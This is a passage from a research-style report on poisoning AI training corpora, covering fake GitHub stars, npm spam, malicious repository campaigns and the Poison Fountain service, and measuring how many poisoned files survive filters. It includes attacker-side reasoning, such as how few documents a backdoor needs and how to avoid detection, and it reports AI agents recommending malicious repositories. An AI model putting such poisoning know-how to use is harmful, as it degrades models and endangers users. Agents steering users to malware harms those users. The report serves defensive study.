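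The lockstep signature identifies accounts that repeatedly act together. Suppose accounts a and b both star repository x in the same week of March, b and c both star y in April, and a and c both star z in May. Any one of these pairs could be a coincidence, but each repository received stars from at least two of the three accounts within a 30-day window. The more often this happens, the less likely it is to be chance.

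A group of at least $n$ accounts and at least $m$ repositories is in lockstep if every repository in it has stars from at least $\rho n$ of the accounts within a period $\Delta t$. StarScout sets $n$ to 50, $m$ to 10, $\rho$ to 0.5 and $\Delta t$ to 30 days, so each of at least ten repositories must have at least 25 stars from the same group of accounts within 30 days. Finding the largest such groups exactly would take too long, so StarScout uses a faster, approximate method that Facebook had used to catch fake likes.

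Some fake accounts also star famous projects that have done nothing wrong, apparently as camouflage. As a last step, StarScout keeps only repositories that had at least one month when they received more than 50 fake stars and over half of their new stars were fake. Fake stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository has ever received.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 1.8% of the stars in the archive, in 26,254 repositories. The last step reduced this to 3.81 million fake stars, from about 301,000 accounts, in 18,617 repositories. The 6.0 million stars and the 18,617 repositories come from different stages of the analysis, though people often quote them together.

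### How reliable the count is

He and colleagues measured how much StarScout misses by testing it on a known malware campaign that had used fake stars. StarScout detected 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%).

False positives are harder to measure, because nobody can tell from a single star whether it is sincere. He and colleagues instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025:

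| | Random sample | Flagged, before the last step | Flagged, after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts deleted | 4% | 19% | 57% |

The last step raised the share of deleted repositories among those flagged by the low-activity signature from 14% to 79%. But GitHub probably deleted most of these repositories for containing malware, so the figures are weaker evidence that StarScout is right about the startups it flags. He et al. point out that even if StarScout were 99% accurate, about 180 innocent repositories would be on the list. They don't think its results alone justify punishing anyone, since GitHub has private information, such as IP addresses, that could confirm or rule out a suspicion.

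Sudden popularity can also be real. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) looked for suspicious stars on GitHub projects for running teams of AI agents. It flagged a star only if it had at least two of three warning signs: it came from a new account, it came from an account with an empty profile, or it arrived in an hour when the project gained 50 or more stars. AutoGPT had a burst of stars that coincided with the popularity of a demo.

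### What the stars achieved

Fake stars became much more common in 2024. That July, almost 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign. Most repositories with such campaigns didn't last long, and 84% had less than ten days of activity. Judging by their names, many of the deleted ones offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware in disguise. A crawler that takes one snapshot of GitHub would miss many repositories like these. Of the flagged repositories still online, AI projects were the largest group that didn't look malicious.

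Few of the flagged repositories reached a large audience. Only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending projects, which covers five programming languages, and only 229 had packages in the registries that programmers install software from.

He and colleagues also examined whether fake stars attracted real ones. They compared each repository's new stars with those it had gained in earlier months, allowing for differences between repositories. A 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more the next month, and its effect stayed positive. The later negative effect of fake stars doesn't prove that they put people off, because somebody who buys stars may also be bad at running a project, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

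*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that found no detectable benefit from adding stars to new Python packages. Shen and Sood identified 622 new packages in April 2023 and picked 100 at random to receive stars from people they knew. They bought 50 more stars each for 25 of the 100. Those 25 gained a median of 69 more stars than packages that received none, and the other 75 gained 19 more. Neither group had detectably more downloads or contributions from other programmers over the following months. Shen and Sood warn that larger or longer campaigns might work, and that their experiment couldn't have detected a small effect.

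Programmers have good reason to check more than the star count, because a bad library wastes their time. A filter that accepts every repository with five stars checks nothing else. Bought stars bring no lasting benefit, which should discourage startups from buying them, but the filter is applied only once, so this wouldn't discourage someone who only wanted to get code into a corpus. Shen and Sood have a similar worry about AI coding agents that choose and install packages with little human oversight.

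### What a five-star minimum did to models

Early developers often assumed that popular code was good code. *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models* (2020) drew its training set from the 100 most-starred C repositories, each with at least 5,500 stars.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), working in BigCode, an open collaboration on code models, tested the assumption in *SantaCoder*. They started with 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript that they had already cleaned. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of it and another on only the files from repositories with at least five stars. The filter removed 69% of the data. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars, so even a one-star minimum would have removed them.

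The researchers then gave both models two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The scores below are the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes a problem's tests. In a third test, the models had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it:

| | Data (GB) | HumanEval | MBPP | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
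| Python | 75.6 → 26.6 | 36% → 31% | 67% → 63% | 42% → 37% |
| Java | 110 → 35.8 | 35% → 30% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 → 20.8 | 33% → 30% | 64% → 59% | 61% → 57% |

The model trained on starred code did worse in every case. When the models had one attempt at each problem, it scored 2 to 6 points lower.

The starred model had less data to learn from, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ben Allal and colleagues noticed that the gap on HumanEval opened early in training, when neither model should have been short of new files. The starred model did do slightly better than the unfiltered one at writing short descriptions of Python functions. The researchers attributed differences on that test to the share of Python in the training data, which the filter had happened to increase.

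In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also compared models trained with and without a five-star minimum. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters. The unfiltered model again scored higher, but the filtered one was better at predicting its own training data. Huang and colleagues think that starred code is of higher quality but less varied, so it is easier to predict but a model learns less from it.

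By contrast, *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, reports better models after adding a set of rules from the StarCoder project to its existing ones. One of the added rules dropped repositories with few or no stars. The others dealt with comments and web page code, and the paper tested them all together, so the star rule may have contributed nothing or even done some harm.

These experiments are now two to four years old, and the models were very small by 2026 standards. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a large recent model. The tests used short, self-contained problems, which may understate the value of popular projects, since a model can probably learn more from them about organising a large program. The training code contained no deliberate poison, so the experiments measure how much a star filter hurts a model's performance but not how much protection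 it provides.

### Two costs of a reputation filter

A five-star minimum would cost an attacker roughly $2 to $10 per repository, because the cheapest merchants that He and colleagues listed had minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. A campaign with 10,000 repositories would need between $24,000 and $100,000, a serious expense for unpaid volunteers. The volunteers could star each other's repositories for free, but doing so at that scale would create the lockstep pattern that StarScout looks for.

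The minimum star count is therefore a reasonable obstacle to general degradation, which needs a huge number of files, but a poor defence against a backdoor. The 250 or so documents that were enough to create a backdoor in UK AISI's experiments could fit in a few repositories.

A minimum star count also excludes the work of honest programmers whom few people have heard of, so models lose the chance to learn from it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses a collection of 116,211 repositories in which AI agents had proposed changes, and only 2,807 of them (2.4%) had more than 100 stars. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), even a minimum of ten stars excludes the vast majority of projects on GitHub.

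Excluding little-known projects could also make some poisoning easier. If a star filter removes ten of the twelve honest examples of code that uses an obscure library, a planted preference competes with only the remaining two.

### Stars as one signal among several

Model developers still use star minimums, but mainly when they want examples of how programmers work together. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance used a small model to score individual files and discarded roughly the worst 10%, regardless of their projects' popularity. But it took records of programmers' changes only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits (saved changes) and 100 days of maintenance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding repositories with few stars or no recent activity from its software engineering data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used highly starred projects in many languages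 but accepted Python projects with as few as five stars to get more variety.

A minimum makes more sense for this kind of data. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that GitHub's many personal and single-use projects don't represent software written by teams. A model trained to review changes the way teams do won't learn much from a project with one author.

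Stars also contain some real information. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) cites earlier research that found they correlate with thorough documentation, regular maintenance and active communities. Stars are easy to buy, but each user can add only one to a project. Swierzy and colleagues judged measures with this limit harder to fake than any others they could assess, including downloads and commit histories. They recommend checking how a project's figures have changed over time and whether they are consistent with each other. Thousands of stars with hardly any downloads, for example, should raise suspicion. They also suggest following references outward from projects known to be honest, much as TrustRank did with links.

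Alternatives to filtering by popularity have weaknesses too. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single training step on a given piece of code improved a model's performance on programming tasks. The most useful code varied from task to task and differed considerably from what two common filters would have chosen. One filter favors text that a model can easily predict, and the other uses a model's quality ratings. Measuring usefulness directly takes too much computation for a whole corpus, and small models were poor at predicting it.

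Stars do less damage when they are used only to choose which of several identical or nearly identical files to keep, because an unpopular file with no duplicates then stays in the corpus. Huang and colleagues used stars this way, although they rejected them as a filter. Tu and colleagues also used stars to choose among duplicates for UltraData-Code.

Curators could also make the star count harder to fake. He and colleagues suggest that GitHub ignore stars from suspicious accounts and give more weight to those from active users or from programmers who use the software. The archive they analysed is public, so curators could discount suspicious stars themselves. An honest project that strangers had starred to cause trouble would then lose only the fake stars.

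## Mass-produced packages and repositories

Besides buying stars to make a single project look popular, people have flooded code-hosting sites with thousands of worthless projects. The largest flood was on npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages of ready-made code for others to install. In 2024 and 2025, people published hundreds of thousands of useless packages there, hoping to earn a cryptocurrency called TEA. They weren't trying to damage AI models, but their campaign shows how much junk a few people with scripts can publish and how long it can stay online.

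### How tea.xyz rewarded packages

Max Howell created Homebrew, a tool for installing software, and made no money from it. According to *What happened to tea* (2026), he co-founded tea.xyz to pay people who maintain open-source packages. The company modelled its scoring formula, teaRank, on Google's PageRank. A package scored higher the more other packages depended on it, directly or indirectly. To claim rewards, the owner added a small file to the package that identified a crypto wallet. In February 2024 tea opened a trial in which people earned points they expected to exchange for tokens later. It reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week.

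The formula had the same weakness that link farms had exploited in PageRank, because it cost nothing to create a package or declare that it depended on another. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025) report in *Spilling the Tea* that teaRank used a logarithmic scale, so each extra dependent package counted for less. Going from 100 dependents to 10,000 only doubles a score on such a scale, but that is still worth doing if the extra 9,900 packages are free. The company also watched for suspicious growth in the number of dependents and the length of dependency chains, but this didn't work well. When Swierzy and colleagues looked up the packages with the highest teaRanks in the trial, most had already disappeared from npm or been replaced with a security placeholder.

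The points also attracted people who couldn't program. *Digital Detritus*, by the security company Phylum, which checks new packages for malware, describes people in tea's chat rooms who admitted knowing nothing about software but wanted the rewards. One member, "Jack", asked in the chat about spam packages while apparently running a large spam campaign. Phylum suspected that whoever ran the account controlled hundreds or even thousands of others, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people took part.

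### How many packages there were

Researchers noticed the flood because publishing suddenly increased. At the start of 2024, Phylum was receiving about 1,500 packages from npm on a normal working day, and on 8 April it received more than 48,000. Phylum's researchers inspected a random 900 of the roughly 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm since February. In *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024), they estimated that 613,000 to 667,000 of the new packages, about five in seven, were tea spam.

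Wyss and colleagues counted far fewer spam packages, 207,101, in a copy of npm made on 17 March 2025. They classed a package as spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had at most 350 downloads a week (a number that bots alone can produce), and either contained a tea file or depended on other tea spam. They then applied the same tests to other tea-related packages by the same authors. In all, they classed 98.6% of the packages registered with tea as spam. Swierzy and colleagues used more conservative rules and found 71,710 spam packages. They checked 100 of these by hand and found no mistakes.

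These estimates are hard to reconcile. Wyss and colleagues found only 535,548 packages with any connection to tea, including legitimate ones, fewer than Phylum's lowest estimate for spam alone. Phylum's researchers also looked for signs such as gibberish names, so they may have counted junk with no link to a registered package. About 200,000 spam packages is probably a safe minimum.

The spam also distorted a common measure of a package's importance, the number of other packages that depend on it directly. When Swierzy and colleagues ranked npm packages by this measure, 532 of the top 1,000 were tea spam. When they also counted indirect dependents, none were. Including indirect dependents would therefore give curators a much better reputation signal, at least until spammers targeted that measure too.

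### How long removal took

npm started removing spam packages in 2024, but Phylum found that people were publishing them faster than npm took them down. A year after the first wave, 93.8% of the packages that Wyss and colleagues had flagged were still available.

The big clean-up came in November 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025), Amazon's researchers introduced a new detection rule, combined with AI, on 24 October to look for tea files, copied code, predictable names and circular dependencies. On 8 November they contacted the Open Source Security Foundation, which maintains a public list of malicious packages, and by 12 November they had found more than 150,000. Two days later, Burckhardt's *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (2025) reported that npm had taken the packages down.

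Removal was therefore quick once somebody supplied a list, but by then some of the spam had been accumulating for nearly two years. AWS compared its total with the 15,000 packages the security company Sonatype had reported in April 2024 and described exponential growth. But estimates from 2024 and early 2025 were already far above 15,000, so many of the packages AWS found may have been old.

AWS also described the packages as self-replicating, and some news reports called them a worm. Burckhardt disagreed, because the publishing script ran only if somebody started it by hand. He traced the packages to about a dozen accounts, an average of more than 12,000 packages each. A limit on how much a new account could publish would have slowed these spammers considerably. RubyGems, the Ruby language's package registry, tightened its limits after a smaller flood in 2024.

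### Whether changing the reward stopped the flood

In the trial's first weeks, people tried to claim other programmers' projects by proposing to add their own tea files to them. After the company closed that loophole, they switched to publishing empty packages, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *teaxyz causes open source software spam problems again*. *Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry* (Gooding, 2024) reported that spam surged in March and April 2024 and again that July. Later trials added identity checks, and one of them had 177,000 verified addresses, according to a September 2025 press release on Business Wire. AWS found the 150,000 packages two months after that release.

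The company stopped paying rewards for the affected period that November and promised new anti-spam rules. The token's price fell 75% in its first hour of open trading, in June 2026. A week later it was worth 86% less than buyers had paid in a public sale the previous September. According to a 2026 filing published by Blockworks, registering a package now costs tokens, so spammers have to pay for each fake one. But the token is worth so little that there is hardly any reason to cheat, so it is too early to tell whether the fee would deter anyone. Changing the rules clearly hadn't stopped the spam while people still expected to be paid.

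### Free T-shirts and an opt-in rule

Hacktoberfest, an annual event run by the cloud company DigitalOcean, had a similar problem with a much smaller prize. Participants earned a free T-shirt by sending pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. In 2020 many sent trivial ones. InfoQ (2020) quoted a maintainer who, with fellow maintainers, had closed 11 spam requests on a single repository in one day. Each request had sent a notification to 485 people, for a total of more than 5,000 notifications.

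DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. According to its *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020), pull requests would from then on count only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged them, approved them or labelled them as accepted. The event continued under the new rules, and the number of projects that had signed up rose from about 2,000 on 3 October to about 63,000 by the end of the month. In its review of the year, DigitalOcean counted 9,598 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as spam or invalid, but many maintainers surely closed spam without labelling it. People also sent 172,599 pull requests to projects that weren't taking part, though DigitalOcean didn't say how many of these were spam or how many came before the change.

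More rules followed in 2021. According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, the organisers began banning people who sent several spam requests.

The T-shirt rule was easier to enforce than tea's rule because someone who knew the project had to approve each contribution. Tea paid for packages that nobody had asked for or reviewed. Requiring maintainers' approval also protects a code corpus, because code from a rejected pull request never enters the project's files.

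But that protection takes maintainers' time. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that low-quality AI-written pull requests increased from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged the ones they identified and typically closed them within three days, but the study can't measure how many bad changes they failed to notice. In a Linux Foundation survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern. GitHub lets maintainers temporarily block contributions from new users, but this also shuts out honest newcomers, as domenic.me pointed out in 2020.

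### FakeGit and Slopinator

Nobody has to approve a new repository, and criminals have long taken advantage of this. *AgentBaiting* (July 2026), from the business browser company Island, describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories. Its operators wanted passwords and access to logged-in accounts. They copied or invented projects, gave them convincing descriptions, and directed visitors to download files that installed malware. More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI agents.

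Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That isn't a count of victims, because people can download a file without running it, and Swierzy and colleagues note that download counts are easy to inflate with software.

FakeGit's repositories came from about 6,600 profiles, so most profiles had only one. Blocking the dozen accounts behind the November tea spam would have stopped over 12,000 packages per account, but blocking a FakeGit profile would usually have removed a single repository.

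The campaign was poorly suited to poisoning a code corpus. The malware was in ZIP files, and The Stack v3, for example, doesn't keep the contents of binary files. Near-duplicate removal would also drop much of the copied source code. In one case the fake had 63 stars and the original had more than 67,000, so a rule that keeps the most-starred copy would keep the original. The fake would, however, pass a five-star minimum. The misleading descriptions are more likely to remain in the corpus because they are ordinary text.

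Those descriptions could already mislead AI agents without being used as training data. When Island asked for particular add-ons, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious repository they had found by searching. Claude Code passed on a malicious repository's installation instructions in one run, but in others it detected the danger and refused to recommend the repository.

A different campaign with almost the same number of repositories may be harder for curators to handle. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) reports that attackers linked to North Korea got into at least 7,609 existing repositories. They altered past commits but kept the original author, message and date. Such a repository has a real owner, a real history and perhaps real stars, so a provenance check would find little wrong unless it compared the files with an earlier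 copy.

Slopinator, a tool released in May 2026, is meant to "destroy the next generation of AI models" by publishing poisoned repositories on GitHub (*Slopinator*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, because doing so would have meant creating accounts and putting poisoned code online. There is little sign that it caught on. A Hacker News post about it seems to have received only a few votes and a couple of comments, and nobody appears to have counted the repositories made with it or reported that GitHub removed any.

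### What a takedown leaves behind

Deleting a repository from GitHub doesn't delete the copies that others have made. If a crawler visited the day before, the files are already in its snapshot, and model developers may use that snapshot for years.

The number of bad repositories in a snapshot depends on how quickly people publish them and how long each one lasts. Once a campaign has been running steadily for a while,

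$$N = \lambda L$$

where $\lambda$ is the number published each day, $L$ is the average number of days before removal, and $N$ is the number online at any moment. If people publish 100 a day and GitHub removes each after ten days, a snapshot can catch about 1,000. If removal takes a year, it can catch 36,500.

GitHub has often removed malicious repositories quickly. In 2022 somebody created thousands of malicious copies of real projects in about three weeks, and GitHub deleted as many as it could find soon after a programmer reported them, according to *GitHub blighted by “researcher” who created thousands of malicious projects* (Ducklin, 2022). But quick removal isn't enough against a very large campaign. Slashdot's *GitHub Besieged By Millions of Malicious Repositories In Ongoing Attack* quotes researchers who said in 2024 that GitHub quickly removed most of the malicious copies but seemed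 to miss many. Those copies were forks, and The Stack v3 skips forks with fewer than five stars, so it would have left out most of them anyway.

Wyss and colleagues keep a copy of npm that saves packages as people upload them. Of the spam packages they identified, nearly 13,000 (6.2%) were still in their copy but no longer on npm. They keep such packages for research, but a code corpus can retain them by accident. The Stack v3's crawl of GitHub ended in August 2025, three months before the big npm clean-up. Phylum had found that nearly every package in the early tea campaigns had a matching GitHub repository, so the crawl may well have picked up some of those repositories.

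Developers could reduce the problem by checking, just before training, which repositories have disappeared since the snapshot, and dropping them. This would probably remove little legitimate code, since few ordinary repositories disappeared in the study of fake stars. But it can't help with a model that has already been trained, or with a bad repository that nobody has noticed.

### What such small shares could achieve

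FakeGit's 7,600 repositories would make up about 0.009% of a collection of 85 million, which is about half as many as The Stack v3 kept. The 150,000 npm packages that AWS found would make up about 0.18% if each had its own repository. Their share of the text would be much smaller, because many of the matching repositories contained little more than a short description and a tea file, according to Phylum.

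The tea packages in their existing form seem unlikely to skew the results of models trained on them, though Phylum warned that they almost certainly would. Many were empty or copies of a few templates, so removing near-duplicates should eliminate most of them, and a model would learn little from the rest.

Deliberately faulty code could do more harm, but 150,000 repositories would still be too few to degrade a model overall if that required even 1% of a corpus. The Stack v3 has about 28,000 tokens per repository, so 1% of it would be about 1.7 million repositories of average size. Planting a preference looks more achievable. If the 0.001% share from the medical experiment also applied to code, 7,600 repositories would need about 6,400 tokens each. They would all have to promote the same claim and differ enough to survive near-duplicate removal.

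A backdoor would need the fewest documents. If 250 are enough, one file from every 30 of FakeGit's repositories would supply them. An attacker planting a backdoor would do better to avoid publishing in bulk, since a sudden jump in new packages led Phylum and Sonatype to the tea packages.

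## Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign to feed faulty code to AI crawlers

Poison Fountain runs a web service that generates faulty code and text, which volunteers feed to AI crawlers through their own websites. The volunteers earn nothing from this and, unlike the people who flooded npm with empty packages, they intend to do harm. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured how many people discuss the campaign, how faulty its output is, and how much of that output crawlers store and filters let through.

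### Who runs it and what they want

The Register, a technology news site, brought the campaign to public attention in January 2026. An anonymous source said its members work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism's account of that report. On the project's website, the members say they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The source told The Register that regulation alone won't work because the technology has already spread around the world, and called the poison a weapon.

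Zhang and colleagues date the service to December 2025 and report that a single developer runs it and opened a subreddit, r/PoisonFountain, in February 2026. Volunteers set up their websites to give AI crawlers faulty code from the service, which generates new material for every request. When the developer improves the service, all the participating sites start serving the new version automatically. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

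A volunteer therefore only has to act once, like the bloggers who linked to Bush's biography. But the bloggers knew what they were linking to. In the thread that atomic128 opened on Hacker News, one poster warned that anyone who blindly relays pages from another server could end up hosting material they don't want.

r/PoisonFountain aims to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year, according to a blog post from April 2026 copied on bubbles.town. The Stack v3 is 15.9 terabytes after filtering, so at that rate the campaign would serve as much material as the whole corpus in 16 days. It would need 200 million crawler requests a day if a typical document is about 5 kilobytes, which is a guess.

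### A small crowd around one developer

Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, and the other four discuss AI in general. The researchers searched for the names of known tools and related phrases, then used a language model to pick out posts that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. Of the 3,312 posts it identified, only 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning.

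Image cloaking was far more popular, with 564 posts in the 21 partisan subreddits alone. Artists use it to alter their pictures slightly so that models learn the wrong things from them. The 4.6% is a share of posts about actions, so it doesn't show how many people have poisoned anything. It is probably too high even as a measure of discussion, because the search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool, such as opting out of training.

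More than a third of the data poisoning posts (59 of the 151) came from r/PoisonFountain. That subreddit had 306 threads by mid-June. Of the 291 posts whose author is known, the developer wrote 156, or 53.6%. The developer also wrote 22.9% of the subreddit's 3,182 comments. Everyone else wrote about 135 posts in four or five months, roughly one a day.

It is harder to tell how many websites take part. Zhang and colleagues also read whole threads, including comments, about nine well-known tools. Poison Fountain came up in 45 of these threads, and in 12 of those somebody claimed to have deployed a tool. The real number of sites may be much larger, since their owners have good reason to hide their participation from the companies they are trying to fool. About 400 sites seem to have joined the "miserable failure" campaign by 2005, and those bloggers needed to influence search results for only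 one obscure phrase.

The people who post about these tools aren't especially abusive. After allowing for how much and where each person posted, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of having posted something toxic, meaning rude enough to make somebody leave the discussion, were about 30% lower for people who had posted about an action. Before that adjustment, 27.4% of them had posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors, but they post more than other people and so have more chances to be rude. Toxicity also depended on the subreddit, with 30.0% of posts toxic in the partisan ones and 4.4% in the general ones. If Reddit removed more of the abuse, most of the discussion of poisoning would probably remain.

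### How faulty the output is

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service, 98% of them unique. They classified 1,003 as code and 968 as text and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 322 by hand. They called a document defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated something false or contained broken logic.

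By this test, 66.5% of the 164 code samples and 69.6% of the 158 text samples were defective. More than half of the code samples misused a real function, and more than half had broken logic. One program, for example, saves an empty value when it has data and tries to save the data when it has none. The text samples, most of them written like technical documentation, mentioned a nonexistent version of Python and, in a news story, a nonexistent baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros.

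The researchers therefore found no fault in about a third of the code, and that third might even help a model. They audited only Poison Fountain's output, so there is no comparable figure for ordinary code, which also contains mistakes, though surely in fewer than two files out of three.

The service's mistakes also rarely repeat, which makes the poison very hard to trace. Every defect the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. They looked for distinctive strings to search for elsewhere, but the faults were all different, and the strings that recurred came from ordinary code the service had reused. They also tried flagging any name missing from a large sample of real code, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in another sample.

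But a model is unlikely to learn a particular falsehood that appears only once in its training data. One Hacker News poster asked how constantly changing poison could achieve any specific aim, since the backdoor research that inspired the campaign used a fixed trigger. It probably can't, but Poison Fountain aims to degrade models in general, which doesn't need a trigger.

### Language models as inspectors

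A laboratory can't have people check billions of files, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do the job. They gave six models the same definitions of a defect that the human annotators had used and compared the verdicts. Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a document defective. Kimi-K2 agreed with the humans on 80% of documents. It labeled 59.6% of them defective and the humans labeled 68.0% defective, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320, or about 53%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves on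 a similar measure.

| Model | Called defective | Agreed with humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The weakest model agreed with the humans less than 68% of the time, the rate it would have reached by calling every document defective. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax-M2.5 flagged close to the right share of documents, but some of those were the wrong ones. The models had the most trouble with broken logic and misused functions, which an inspector can recognise only by following the whole document.

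Kimi-K2's figures imply that it caught about 173 of the 219 defective documents and wrongly flagged about 19 of the 103 sound ones. A filter that removed four fifths of the poison would be useful, but if it wrongly flagged ordinary code at the same rate, a developer would also lose nearly a fifth of the unpoisoned files, which make up almost all of the corpus. The sound documents also came from Poison Fountain, so the error rate on ordinary code could be quite different.

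None of the six models was among the strongest by November 2026, and the researchers didn't adjust their prompt to improve the results. A laboratory could very likely do better with its best model, but running that model on every file would cost far more.

### What a crawler stored

Operators of commercial crawlers don't disclose what they store, so Zhang and colleagues looked in Common Crawl, which publishes both its index and its pages. They gathered 173 possible addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight where community members said a tool was serving generated material. They then downloaded every page Common Crawl had stored from those sites.

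From January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured Poison Fountain's output 14 times, ten times as code and four times as text. All 14 captures came from the developer's own site. The researchers found one site where somebody else had deployed Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of that site.

The volunteers' measured contribution to Common Crawl is therefore zero. But one site is weak evidence about the rest, and the AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more. Even so, 14 documents in six months is tiny for a campaign whose goal is to serve a terabyte a day.

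Common Crawl stored much more from crawler traps, which are programs that lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time and bandwidth. The best-known trap, Nepenthes, dates from January 2025. Its developer, Aaron, said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that he was shocked by how quickly Nepenthes became popular, though only a handful of site owners had contacted him about it. He urged people to fight back even if it didn't work.

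The mazes seem to trap crawlers. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of another trap, Iocaine, and on a normal site with similar pages. The crawler finished the normal site after 395 requests. In the trap, it found more than four new addresses with every request and still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler can escape if its operator limits how many pages it takes from one site.

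The maze on the Nepenthes developer's site supplied 495 different documents to Common Crawl in the same six months. A trap that a blogger built supplied 55, because it showed the same few pages under many addresses. Two other sites, both run by Iocaine's developer, supplied 4,353, but the researchers left these out of their main count because nobody on Reddit had disclosed them. The tools' own developers also ran all three disclosed sites, so the captures can't show how well the tools work for ordinary users.

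One page from the Nepenthes maze ended up in FineWeb, an open training corpus of web text that covers Common Crawl's pages up to June 2025. Two of the crawls that FineWeb drew on had captured 36 pages from the maze. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's more than 443 million documents from those crawls and found one of them. Their tests of FineWeb's filters had suggested that 3.0% of such pages would survive, or about one of the 36 (1.08). The page is nonsense, with phrases like "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

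Poison Fountain started too late to be in that version of FineWeb. At the 13.0% survival rate the researchers measured, a similar pipeline would have kept an average of about 0.5 of the campaign's four stored text documents.

### What the filters removed

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public pipelines for web text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and ran Poison Fountain's text through them, along with several kinds of text for comparison. The table shows how much of each survived:

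| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary web pages, any language | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary web pages in English | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

DCLM's 0.1% overstates how well it defends against Poison Fountain, because DCLM removes almost everything. It kept only 1.2% of a sample from FineWeb, whose text had already passed another set of filters. Used alone, DCLM's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and only 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

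The filters removed Poison Fountain text mainly because of its page format, not its errors. A single formatting rule accounted for 97% of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Text from the blogger's homemade trap, which is also nonsense, passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time because its pages had a more acceptable layout.

These results are evidence against one Hacker News sceptic's view that simple statistical checks would easily detect the poison. One such check measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and Poison Fountain's text was more predictable than FineWeb's. The sceptics were right about most text from Nepenthes and Iocaine, which the filters did remove.

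The results for code are worse for developers. The researchers tested the filtering pipeline from StarCoder2, the successor to StarCoder. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of 2,000 ordinary files from GitHub repositories with between 5 and 500 stars, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the poisoned code samples that the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after, so the pipeline did nothing to separate faulty code from sound code.

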